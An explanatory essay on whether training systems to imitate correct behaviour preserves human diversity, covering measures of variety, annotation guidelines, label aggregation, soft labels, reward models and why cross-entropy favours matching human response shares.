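# Can training a system to imitate correct behaviour capture the full diversity of human behaviour?

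## What it means to imitate correct behaviour

In machine learning, imitation means training a system to reproduce behaviour that people have recorded or marked as correct. A spam filter learns from messages that people have sorted, a translation system learns from sentences that translators have translated, and a chat assistant learns from text that people wrote and replies that annotators approved. Imitation is simplest where each situation has one right response, but many situations have several. People word an apology, summarise an article or steer round a parked van in different ways, and often none of them is wrong. The question is whether a system that learns from correct examples can reproduce this full range of behaviour or only part of it.

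Calling behaviour "correct" presupposes a standard, which may come from annotators, written guidelines or the training objective.

"Imitation" has a narrow sense and a broad one. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) uses the narrow sense, in which an expert demonstrates a task and an algorithm trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to replicate the expert's behaviour. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the broad sense in *How common is imitation?* (2016), where he argued that imitation is a dominant way of training and that researchers overlook this because few of them use the word. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, and voice transcription systems copy human transcribers. Christiano named game-playing systems and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a score for its results, as exceptions. He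 also conceded that imitation isn't necessarily a useful way to think about ordinary supervised training. It is useful for studying variety, because whenever a system is trained to reproduce what people did, one can ask how much those people differed. Language models, which mostly came to prominence after his note, combine imitation with other kinds of training. Their long first stage copies text, and later stages add comparisons and scores.

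### How a system learns from examples

Training by imitation starts with a dataset of situations paired with responses. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a person who steers an agent with a keyboard, making it move forward, turn left or stop according to what she perceives. The dataset records each situation with the action she chose. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the response is the next token, which is a word or part of one.

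From these pairs the model learns to assign probabilities. It computes a score for every possible response, and a function known to programmers as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

q(a) = exp(score of a) / Σ exp(score of b), summing over every possible response b

The resulting probabilities are all above zero and add up to one. Training adjusts the model so that the recorded responses become more probable. The software then usually picks a response at random according to these probabilities, drawing one token at a time for longer text. This design allows varied behaviour. If a model gives one response a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, both will turn up over many draws.

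We will use an invented example throughout. A colleague writes that she will be ten minutes late. People send one of four acceptable replies: "No problem" (A), "Thanks for letting me know" (B), "See you soon" (C) or "Take your time" (D). Half send A, 30 per cent send B, 15 per cent send C and 5 per cent send D. These shares are the target distribution, meaning the share of people in a specified population and situation who do each possible thing.

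Modern language models are trained in several stages, with different data at each stage. Most companies don't publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI has published everything about one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is therefore a useful guide to these stages.

Training begins with predicting text. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources and academic papers, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to teach it to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and has not been trained as an assistant. Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict text, but from a smaller and more carefully selected set of example responses chosen by its makers.

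Preference training instead uses judgements of which of two responses is better. Some developers train a separate model to score responses in line with those judgements, then train the language model to earn high scores. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate scoring model. They then added a round of reinforcement learning, including on mathematics and code, where software can check the answer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the base stages took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about nine.

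Base training and fine-tuning overlap. Olmo 3's developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the second part of base training, and their fine-tuning data include machine-generated examples. A base model is therefore not purely a model of how people write, and fine-tuning may teach it to copy another model's habits as well as people's.

### Four kinds of variation, and error

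Replies to one prompt can differ because the same person acts differently on different occasions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 US adults questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated them two weeks later (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*). On average, people gave the same answer as before 79.5 per cent of the time. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, has a similar figure of 81.72 per cent for different tasks, though its scoring gives partial credit for near misses on numerical questions.

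People also differ from one another in lasting ways. In the data of Park and colleagues, guessing the sample's most common answer to every question would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time. If everyone wavered between the options in the same proportions, people would match their own earlier answers no more often than that. They matched them far more often, so much of the spread must come from stable differences between people.

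A third source of variation is group membership, since countries, generations and political camps lean towards different answers. These group differences may explain less of the variation than one would expect. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) tried to predict how 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries answered 15 attitude questions, using profiles that covered personal values as well as country and social position. The profiles accounted for 19.2 per cent of the variance in human answers. The other four fifths was variation among people whose profiles gave the same prediction. Because each person answered only once, that remainder combines lasting individual differences, wavering and measurement error.

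The same person may also respond differently in different circumstances, writing "Take your time" to a friend and "Thanks for letting me know" to a client. If the dataset records the recipient, these replies belong to two situations, but otherwise they look like two responses to the same prompt. Circumstances can also affect some people more than others. Park and colleagues point to research in which having a reputation at stake increased generosity more among relatively self-interested people than among prosocial ones.

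None of these differences are errors. Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) called plausible differences in annotation "human label variation" and distinguished them from differences caused by, for example, slips of attention. Someone who misreads the colleague's message as a cancellation and replies "Another day, then" has made an error, however many people do the same.

In practice the two come mixed, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to think about pulling them apart. They treat the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as the outcome of several parts:

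label(i, j, t) ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

Here μ_j is the reading of the item that people share, and δ_ij is the annotator's own stable departure from it. The remaining terms affect how reliably she expresses her view. They are the item's ambiguity (β_j), her lasting tendencies, such as a habit of missing sarcasm (ρ_i), and things that vary between occasions, such as tiredness (σ_ijt). If two annotators disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each gives the same verdict every time and stands by it, their disagreement belongs to δ. If an annotator considers sarcasm offensive but keeps failing to notice it, she is wrong by her own standards, and the error belongs to ρ.

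Asking whether people stand by their answers can help distinguish variation from error. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset of judgements on whether one sentence follows from another, annotators explained their labels and later reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Apparent variation often turned out to contain errors. The test has limits, since a person can stand by a mistake. The framework also treats changes in a person's answers from one occasion to the next as error, which suits labelling better than conversation. This is reasonable when the task is to say whether Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, but a person who writes "No problem" on Monday and "See you soon" on Tuesday hasn't made a mistake on either day.

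### What "capturing" diversity can mean

A claim that a model captures human diversity could mean at least three things, which Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) name in *Spectrum Tuning*.

Valid output coverage means that the model can produce each acceptable behaviour. It was measured on 22 tasks with many valid answers by drawing 100 outputs per task and counting the distinct valid ones. In the example, a model passes if it produces all of A, B, C and D.

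Distributional alignment also requires the model to send each reply as often as people do, which means A half the time and D one time in twenty. A model that sent all four replies equally often would have perfect coverage but would not match these rates.

In-context steerability is a model's ability to adapt to a particular person or context from a description or a few earlier examples. Given examples of someone habitually writing "See you soon", a model with this ability would raise the probability of C for that person.

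How these abilities relate depends on whether the variation is between people or within each person. Suppose two towns both have the shares 50, 30, 15 and 5. In the first, half the residents always send A, 30 per cent always send B, and so on. In the second, every resident mixes all four replies in those same proportions. A survey that collects one reply from each resident cannot distinguish the towns, and a model that learned the survey perfectly would have the right rates in both. But one earlier reply from a resident is enough to predict her next reply in the first town, while it doesn't help at all in the second.

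Suppose a system predicts each resident's most likely reply from everything they have sent before. In the town of fixed habits, it is always right, and its predictions add up to the true shares. In the town of mixers, its best guess for everybody is A, so B, C and D disappear from the results even though no individual guess could have been better. Park and colleagues warn of a similar problem in real data, where a simulation can predict each person's answers well and still compress the variance of the whole sample. Success with individuals and success with a population therefore have to be checked separately, and capturing "the full diversity of human behaviour", taken literally, requires coverage, rates and fit to the person all at once.

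### Measures of variety

The simplest measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are the same. For a distribution p it is the sum of the squared shares:

C(p) = Σ p(a)²

In the example this comes to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.365. Two people picked at random send the same reply a little more than a third of the time. The number rises as variety falls, which is awkward, so it helps to turn it upside down. The effective number is

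N(p) = 1 / C(p)

and here it is about 2.7. The four replies, unequal as they are, provide as much variety as 2.7 equally common ones would. Ecologists use the same calculation to count species in a habitat, where a rare species also adds little to the total.

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compare a model with people by dividing the model's collision probability, the chance that two outputs match, by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model's outputs are as varied as people's. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, meaning the model concentrates on a few responses more than the target distribution does, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion, meaning its outputs vary more than people's. Whole essays or computer programs almost never match exactly, so for programs they use the average similarity between two outputs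 instead of the chance of a match.

Collision probability measures how much variety there is and ignores which responses supply it. KL divergence fills that gap. It measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

with p for the people, q for the model and natural logarithms throughout. It is zero when the two are equal and grows when the model gives little probability to things people actually do. If the model gives no probability at all to something that people do, KL divergence is infinite.

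Temperature is a setting at generation time and not a measure, but it moves all the measures. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

q_T(a) = q(a)^(1/T) / Σ q(b)^(1/T)

Setting T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Values below 1 make likely responses more likely and rare ones rarer, while values above 1 make the probabilities more even. The table applies the measures to the people in the example and to four imaginary models.

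| Source of replies | A / B / C / D, per cent | Collision probability | Effective number | KL divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 / 30 / 15 / 5 | 0.365 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Perfect copy, run at temperature 0.5 | 68 / 25 / 6 / 1 | 0.534 | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| Always A | 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| All four equally often | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Human shares in reverse | 5 / 15 / 30 / 50 | 0.365 | 2.7 | 1.14 |

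The reversed model has exactly as much variety as humans, and only the last column shows that it is wrong about every reply. However, Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence, so a model that predicts people well enough must also have roughly the right amount of variety.

The copy at temperature 0.5 learned the human shares perfectly, then lost about a third of its effective number because of the temperature setting. It also shows why coverage is a matter of degree. Softmax never gives a reply a probability of exactly zero, so the model can still send D. But D's share has dropped from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, so someone who draws 100 replies has an even chance of never seeing it.

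One common way of scoring models favours those that lose variety. Suppose a benchmark counts how often a model's reply matches that of a randomly chosen person. A model that always sends A, as half of people do, scores 50 per cent, while a faithful copy of the population scores 36.5 per cent, the chance that two randomly chosen people send the same reply (the collision probability).

Variety can be lost at several points between people's behaviour and a model's output. Annotators following guidelines may keep one reply as correct and discard the rest before training begins. The dataset may also contain no examples of some acceptable replies, or of situations the system later encounters. The loss function, the quantity that training minimises, determines what a model does with several right answers to one prompt. With physical actions, the model may blend two good movements into a bad one.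 Preference and reward training may push the model towards whichever acceptable reply scores highest, and the settings at generation can narrow its output further. Researchers need to measure how much variety a language model has lost, compared with both its own earlier stages and people, before they can judge which changes to training or sampling would keep more of it.

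## How annotators and guidelines decide what counts as correct

Developers usually decide what counts as correct before training begins, and their decision can remove variety in behaviour or preserve most of it. Much depends on whether the standard only separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour or also ranks acceptable behaviour.

In the example of the colleague who will be ten minutes late, suppose a company deletes "Take your time" (D) from the training data because it thinks the reply could sound sarcastic. The company has applied a pass/fail standard, which separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones without ranking them. The other replies keep their relative proportions, so "No problem" (A) now makes up 52.6 per cent of the data, "Thanks for letting me know" (B) 31.6 per cent and "See you soon" (C) 15.8 per cent. The effective number falls only from 2.7 to 2.5. Suppose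 instead that the company asks which reply is best, is told that it is A, and keeps only that reply. It has then applied a ranking standard and used only the top rank. This removes B and C, although nobody objected to them, and reduces the effective number to 1.

Human norms seem to work largely by classifying behaviours as acceptable or unacceptable. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes societies as doing this rather than giving everyone the same preferences. The classification can depend on who is acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* points out that some norms apply only to certain people, such as those in positions of leadership. A manager can say "Take your time" to a new employee more easily than the new employee can say it to her.

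### Can a system learn norms by watching people?

In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski accepts that behaviour carries a lot of information about norms, but argues that a system can't work out what is correct from behaviour alone. If it could, developers wouldn't need annotators. His main example is language. People make typos and grammatical slips, so a child learning to write has to treat some of what she reads as mistakes, whereas a language model trained to predict text learns to reproduce the mistakes too. Demski adds that people are better at recognising correct usage than at producing it, and that they can state some of the rules but never all of them. He doesn't regard behaviour, judgements or rules as completely reliable.

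The claim holds up if "behaviour" means only the responses. Suppose people in two offices send the four replies in the same shares, 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. In one office everybody thinks D is fine, though few people use it. In the other everybody thinks D is rude, and the 5 per cent who send it weren't paying attention. The two sets of replies are identical as data, so no model trained on them alone could learn that D is acceptable in only one office. Counting replies doesn't show which are acceptable either, because some mistakes are common and some good replies are rare.

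But people also react to one another. In the second office, somebody who sends D might get a cold reply or apologise the next day. Text from the internet is full of corrections, complaints and style guides, so a language model has far more evidence about norms than a tally of replies would provide. This weakens Demski's claim in practice but doesn't refute it. A model could learn from those reactions that D is rude and still send it one time in twenty, because accurate prediction requires it to. Something other than prediction has to make the model follow the norm it has learned.

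Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and someone who signs as Jérémy reviewed Demski's post and agreed that observing people directly isn't enough. But they objected to using language as the example, because language has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and readers of fiction disagree about what they will accept. This matters for variety because Demski imagines a system that outdoes people by making no spelling errors and by writing more exciting prose. Spelling is close to pass/fail, but excitement has to be ranked, and readers would rank the same texts differently.

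Others have reached conclusions like Demski's, also by argument rather than experiment. Olson, writing on machine ethics, says that systems which learn norms purely from data depend on luck in which data they receive. *Understanding the spirit of a norm* argues that robots need common-sense inference as well as data, because a rigid reading of a norm often misses its point.

### From recruitment to a single label

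Developers therefore ask people to judge, and must first choose whom to ask. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that this choice affects the labels. Non-Black annotators, for example, were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and young adults were more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. Some projects recruit from a particular population, as when researchers asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at journalists like themselves. Representing a population properly is expensive, because Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens of annotators per item, if not hundreds. One toxicity study recruited 641 people but had them label only 15 examples.

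Annotators may not supply their own judgement. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) cites a study in which 33 to 46 per cent of crowd workers used language models for writing tasks. If annotators also use them to label data, some of the judgements recorded as human come from a model.

Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation guidelines, under which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive ones, under which they all apply one set interpretation, even if they disagree with it. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also recommends the prescriptive approach for moderation. Röttger and colleagues criticise most dataset creators for choosing neither approach, which leaves them with labels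 that record neither a clear range of opinion nor a consistent rule.

To compare descriptive and prescriptive labelling, Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, with only a short definition. Agreement averaged 73.9 per cent in the descriptive group, 93.7 per cent in the prescriptive group and 72.5 per cent in the control group. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively.

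Researchers normally measure agreement over pairs of annotators, so these percentages are collision probabilities. Detailed guidelines removed most of the variety in the labels, while a short definition removed none. The experiment was small and does not show whether the prescriptive group changed their minds about hatefulness. They may have recorded something other than their own views. A developer who received only their labels could not tell that people without guidelines disagree roughly a quarter of the time.

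Prescriptive guidelines make a system's behaviour uniform when its job is to produce the labels, as with a hate speech detector. They don't necessarily do so for a chat assistant, where the labels are used to filter its replies. A detailed rule about which replies are rude could bring annotators into near-perfect agreement and still allow several different replies.

Once the guidelines are set, the number of labels per item determines how much disagreement a developer can see. Suppose 60 per cent of a population would call a post hateful and 40 per cent wouldn't. Five annotators picked at random will be unanimous about 9 per cent of the time, so some deeply contested posts will look uncontroversial. The developer then aggregates the labels, usually by majority vote. If the whole population voted on 100 such posts, all 100 would be labelled "hateful", and the final labels wouldn't record the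 40 per cent of judgements that disagreed.

Smaller panels produce more varied labels, but only by chance. A random panel of five will call about 68 of the 100 posts hateful and the other 32 not hateful. A panel of 101 will call about 98 of them hateful. Hiring more annotators and taking a majority vote therefore makes the labels more uniform. This is useful when the question has a right answer. If five annotators are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94 per cent of the time. But when annotators disagree because they hold different opinions, the vote removes the minority opinion from the label.

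A model can benefit from the same effect. If it learns how often people give each answer and then always gives the most common one, it will be right more often than most of the people it copied. Demski's remark that a system trained only to imitate should never exceed human performance is therefore too strong. However, the system improves by dropping minority answers.

Aggregation can also discard the same people's judgements repeatedly. If the 40 per cent are a stable group, for instance speakers of a dialect that others find aggressive, their reading never reaches the model. Röttger and colleagues warn that aggregation discards minority beliefs in this way. Yet according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public datasets for preference training either have one annotator per item or reduce several annotators' labels to a single consensus label.

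### What annotators disagree about

For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose creators had released only aggregated ones. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators judged each pair, saying which response they preferred and how strongly, or calling it a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues called a pair divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

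The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The table gives the main ones. A pair can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref, per cent of divided pairs | HelpSteer2, per cent of divided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
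| Prompt open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Two different refusals | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |

In MultiPref, annotators compared two responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. The annotators disagreed about which was better, and neither group was wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes and interpretations influence over 75 per cent of the disagreements, and that annotator error accounts for a minority of them.

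That figure is rough because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the annotators. A careless click on a long answer would look like a preference for long answers. When three of the researchers categorised the same examples separately, they agreed only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). The last row of the table covers faults in the responses, such as false claims, that some annotators missed or considered less serious than others did, so it doesn't measure carelessness either. Even so, length and format come up so often that it is hard to attribute most of the disagreement to carelessness.

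The task contributes to the problem because it required annotators to rank two responses. If asked only whether each necklace answer was acceptable, many of them might have accepted both.

Zhang and colleagues also examined what reward models, the scoring models of preference training, learn from such data. The usual version, called Bradley–Terry, turns the difference between two responses' scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that an annotator prefers A to B:

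P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 60 per cent of annotators prefer A, the model should assign a probability of 0.6 to A being preferred, which requires a score difference of about 0.41. But after a majority vote the data record only "A", as if everyone had agreed. Training then favours a much larger score difference.

The researchers trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on held-out pairs. The model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.786 where annotators agreed, 0.798 where they were divided, and 0.820 where they had strong preferences in opposite directions. For HelpSteer2, the average was slightly lower where annotators were divided (0.722) than where they agreed (0.751).

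Keeping every individual label didn't solve the problem. Confidence on MultiPref fell to 0.669 for agreed pairs and 0.663 for divided ones, so the model became less confident overall without learning where people disagree. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response did better. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a divided pair as more divisive than an agreed one, where guessing gives 0.5. Their single-score models got between 0.44 and 0.49, and the models they proposed got between 0.58 and 0.65, with little or no loss of accuracy in predicting which response people preferred. Even at 0.65, a model still misses a lot of disagreement.

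Developers increasingly use language models as judges, but the models' verdicts don't show where people disagree. In the same research, one such judge declared a winner in 73.8 per cent of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73.1 per cent of those they agreed on. When people were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. An assistant that followed a stricter but defensible policy would therefore score lower.

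### Judging a feature and judging a violation

Annotators can also apply the same rule more or less strictly depending on the question they are asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, the researchers had 20 online workers judge each of 2,000 images or comments under each of two conditions.

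In one condition, workers marked which features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker had marked any of the three. In the other, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

People found more violations when they only marked features, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. On average, the share of workers whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the conditions by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 37.8 per cent of individual meals, and for 63 per cent of the meals that were contentious to begin with. Comments had the lowest proportion of significant differences, at 3.5 per cent.

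Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the workers who marked features lacked context, since the same outfit can count as showing a lot of skin at an office but not at a party. They told a further set of workers what the setting was, and the gap remained. They suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm somebody, whereas a wrong description harms nobody.

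The gap carried over to trained models, which wrongly flagged more violations when trained on the feature labels than when trained on direct verdicts. The loss of accuracy was as large as when the researchers corrupted 20 to 40 per cent of the labels or discarded 50 to 95 per cent of the data.

The direction of the error matters most for variety, because developers who assemble a rule from feature labels get a stricter filter than they would from people applying the rule. If they use that filter to choose which behaviour to imitate, they will discard borderline outfits and comments that most people would have allowed. This is an inference from a study of classifiers, with workers from one platform and rules that the researchers made up, and other rules might produce a smaller gap. It does show that a pass/fail standard preserves variety only if annotators accept and reject the same behaviour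 that people applying the rule would.

### Keeping the disagreement in the data

A developer who wants to keep annotators' disagreement can store a soft label, the distribution of their answers, instead of a single answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a sarcasm dataset. Steve says "hi!" and the response is "hi". Four people rated the response's sarcasm from 1 to 6, giving it 1, 3, 1 and 2. The soft label assigns 0.5 to a rating of 1 and 0.25 each to ratings of 2 and 3.

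Averaging the ratings would be a poor substitute. In another dataset, annotators rated from −5 to 5 whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean of 1.25 indicates a weak yes, but two annotators answered no and the other two gave a strong yes.

A soft label of 60/40 might mean that 60 per cent of people are sure of one reading and 40 per cent are sure of the other, or that everybody leans slightly towards the same reading. Demski discusses soft labels in the second sense, as a way of giving a system uncertain feedback, such as that a picture is 90 per cent likely to show a cat. A system that simulates public opinion should reproduce a real split between people, but slight uncertainty among annotators is no reason for it to call a cat a dog one time in ten.

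Predicting each annotator's labels keeps more information, because only separate records can show whether a disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. Leonardelli and colleagues ran a 2025 competition with tasks for both kinds of prediction, on datasets covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. Of the 15 teams that entered, 11 tried to predict individuals' labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a language model examples of how a particular annotator had labelled other items and asked it to label a new one in the same way. This worked well for individuals, and combining the predictions produced competitive soft labels too. Another team gave its model the annotators' age, gender and other characteristics, and found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions most.

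These results come from very small groups of annotators. In two of the four datasets, the same four people labelled everything. A model can learn to predict how those four people label sentences and still be poor at predicting how people across a country would disagree about them.

Keeping annotators' disagreement needn't make a model worse at ordinary tasks. Röttger and colleagues cite work on detecting abusive language in which models that learned each annotator's labels separately did better than standard models, even at predicting the majority label.

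### Telling mistakes from variation

Soft labels preserve annotators' mistakes as well as their opinions. If every annotator clicks the wrong button 5 per cent of the time, a model that learns the labels perfectly will give the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends preventing some of these mistakes with clearer instructions, better annotator training and a better interface. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) advises against assuming at the outset that the remaining disagreement is all meaningful or all noise.

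Leonardelli and colleagues report that four annotators of VariErr NLI wrote 1,933 explanations for 500 items and then, in a review round, made 7,732 judgements on whether those explanations were valid. That is more than 15 judgements per item on top of the original labelling, which is too expensive to repeat across millions of examples. *EVADE* (2025) therefore uses language models to generate explanations for possible labels and then check them. However, a model may accept reasons that are common in its training data and reject an unusual but legitimate reading as a mistake, which would remove the variety the check was supposed to protect.

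Chew and colleagues' statistical framework includes a diagnostic for whether a task is better modelled with one truth shared by all annotators or a separate truth for each. A developer could use the diagnostic before deciding whether to settle labels by vote.

Changes in one annotator's labels are harder to interpret. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* recommends recording how a single expert repeatedly labels the same text. Its expert divided the text at consistent points but assigned the segments different functions on different occasions. Language models that repeated the task tended to start the same functions at the same places each time. The paper treats the expert's shifting labels as evidence that a passage can have more than one legitimate reading, which merging several annotators' labels would hide. The framework of Chew and colleagues would count the same shifts as error. With one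 annotator, we can't tell how typical the pattern is, but the stable boundaries suggest that the expert wasn't labelling at random.

### Where one fixed label is the right choice

Fixed labels still have advantages. When a question has a factual answer, annotators disagree mostly because some of them don't know it or aren't paying attention, so a vote or an expert's correction improves the data. Prescriptive guidelines also make careless work easier to find. Röttger and colleagues point out that under such guidelines, every disagreement means that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and the developer can fix either. Under descriptive guidelines, a developer who sees two different labels can't tell whether they reflect two opinions or one opinion and a mistake.

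Safety rules and content policies need fixed labels because users are entitled to the same verdict on the same post, however divided the public may be. Suppose 60 per cent of people consider a post hateful, and a moderation system reproduces that split by choosing at random. It will delete the post when one user publishes it and leave it up when another does. Users can also read and challenge a written rule. But somebody has to choose which interpretation becomes the rule, and Röttger and colleagues warn that marginalised people may have no part in that choice.

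The argument applies to whether the assistant should refuse, but not to how it should refuse. Zhang and colleagues categorised pairs of responses in MultiPref that annotators disagreed about, and in a fifth of them the two responses were different refusals. Annotators who agree that an assistant should turn down a request can still differ over whether it should explain itself, suggest professional help or just decline. A rule that the assistant must refuse allows all of these responses, and this variety is lost only if the developer then picks one refusal as the best.

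## What likelihood training does when several answers are right

If the developer keeps several acceptable replies to the same message in the data, what the model learns from them depends on the loss function. Base training and supervised fine-tuning on text both usually use cross-entropy. This loss is lowest when the model gives each reply as often as people do, and very high when the model always gives the most common one.

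### Why copying the shares gives the lowest loss

For each recorded reply, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that reply. If somebody answered the late colleague with "No problem" (A) and the model had given A a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Had the model given it 0.01, the loss would be 4.61. Averaged over a population that sends each reply a with frequency p(a), the loss is

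L(q) = −Σ p(a) · log q(a)

Each record on its own pushes the model towards giving that one reply all the time, but records of the other replies push back. To find where these pressures balance, write the loss in terms of the scores s(a) that softmax turns into probabilities:

L = log Σ exp(s(b)) − Σ p(a) · s(a)

The slope of the loss with respect to one score is then

∂L/∂s(a) = q(a) − p(a)

Training moves each score against its slope, so it raises the score of any reply that the model gives less often than people do and lowers the score of any reply it gives more often. The slopes are all zero only when q equals p for every reply, and because the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the scores, that point is the minimum.

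A model that sends A 97 per cent of the time and each of the other three replies 1 per cent of the time has a loss of 2.318, compared with 1.386 for a model that sends all four equally often and 1.142 for one that matches the human shares. Training lowers A's score, because its slope is 0.97 − 0.50 = 0.47, and raises the score of "Thanks for letting me know" (B), because its slope is 0.01 − 0.30 = −0.29. If a model gave A a probability of exactly 1, its loss would be infinite as soon as anybody sent B.

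No model can get its loss below 1.142, the entropy of the replies, because that part of the loss comes from people's own variation. The rest is the KL divergence from people to the model, which for the equal-shares model is 1.386 − 1.142 = 0.244.

The same reasoning applies to longer replies. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so the loss for the text is the sum of the token losses. A model with the right shares for every next token therefore also has the right shares for complete replies.

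### Scoring only the top answer

The benchmark described earlier, which counts matches with a randomly chosen person, would make a very different training rule. A model's expected score on it is

Σ p(a) · q(a)

This is a weighted average of the human shares, so the model does best by always sending A. Moving ten percentage points of probability from A to B would lower the average by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.02.

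Under this rule the model needs to know only which reply is commonest. It would behave in the same way if people's shares were 26, 25, 25 and 24 per cent. Cross-entropy requires it to know how common each reply is, because the logarithm makes neglecting a reply more and more costly as its probability approaches zero. (Squared error, a common loss for numerical actions such as steering angles, has its minimum at the average of what people did, which may be something nobody did.)

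### What has to hold in practice

The derivation assumes that the model is trained on the whole population's replies. With only ten recorded replies, there is a 60 per cent chance that "Take your time" (D) is not among them. Most prompts in real data occur only once, so a model has to estimate each reply's share for a given prompt from what people wrote in similar situations.

The model must also be able to fit the distribution. A language model uses one set of parameters for every prompt, and a small model may not be able to get the shares of answers right for one prompt without making them worse for another.

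Finally, the software has to sample at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The squares of the human shares are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.365. Dividing by that total gives the 68, 25, 6 and 1 per cent seen earlier, with an effective number of 1.9 instead of 2.7. A goes from being ten times as common as D to a hundred times as common. At temperature 0.1, the model would send A more than 99 per cent of the time. The model's learned probabilities stay the same throughout, so setting the temperature back to 1 would restore the other replies.

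Raising the temperature works less well when the model has become too concentrated. In principle, a model that had learned 68/25/6/1 would produce the human shares at temperature 2. But real models also give tiny probabilities to a huge number of bad continuations. If a thousand nonsensical replies equally shared 1 per cent of the probability, they would make up about 66 per cent of the output at temperature 2.

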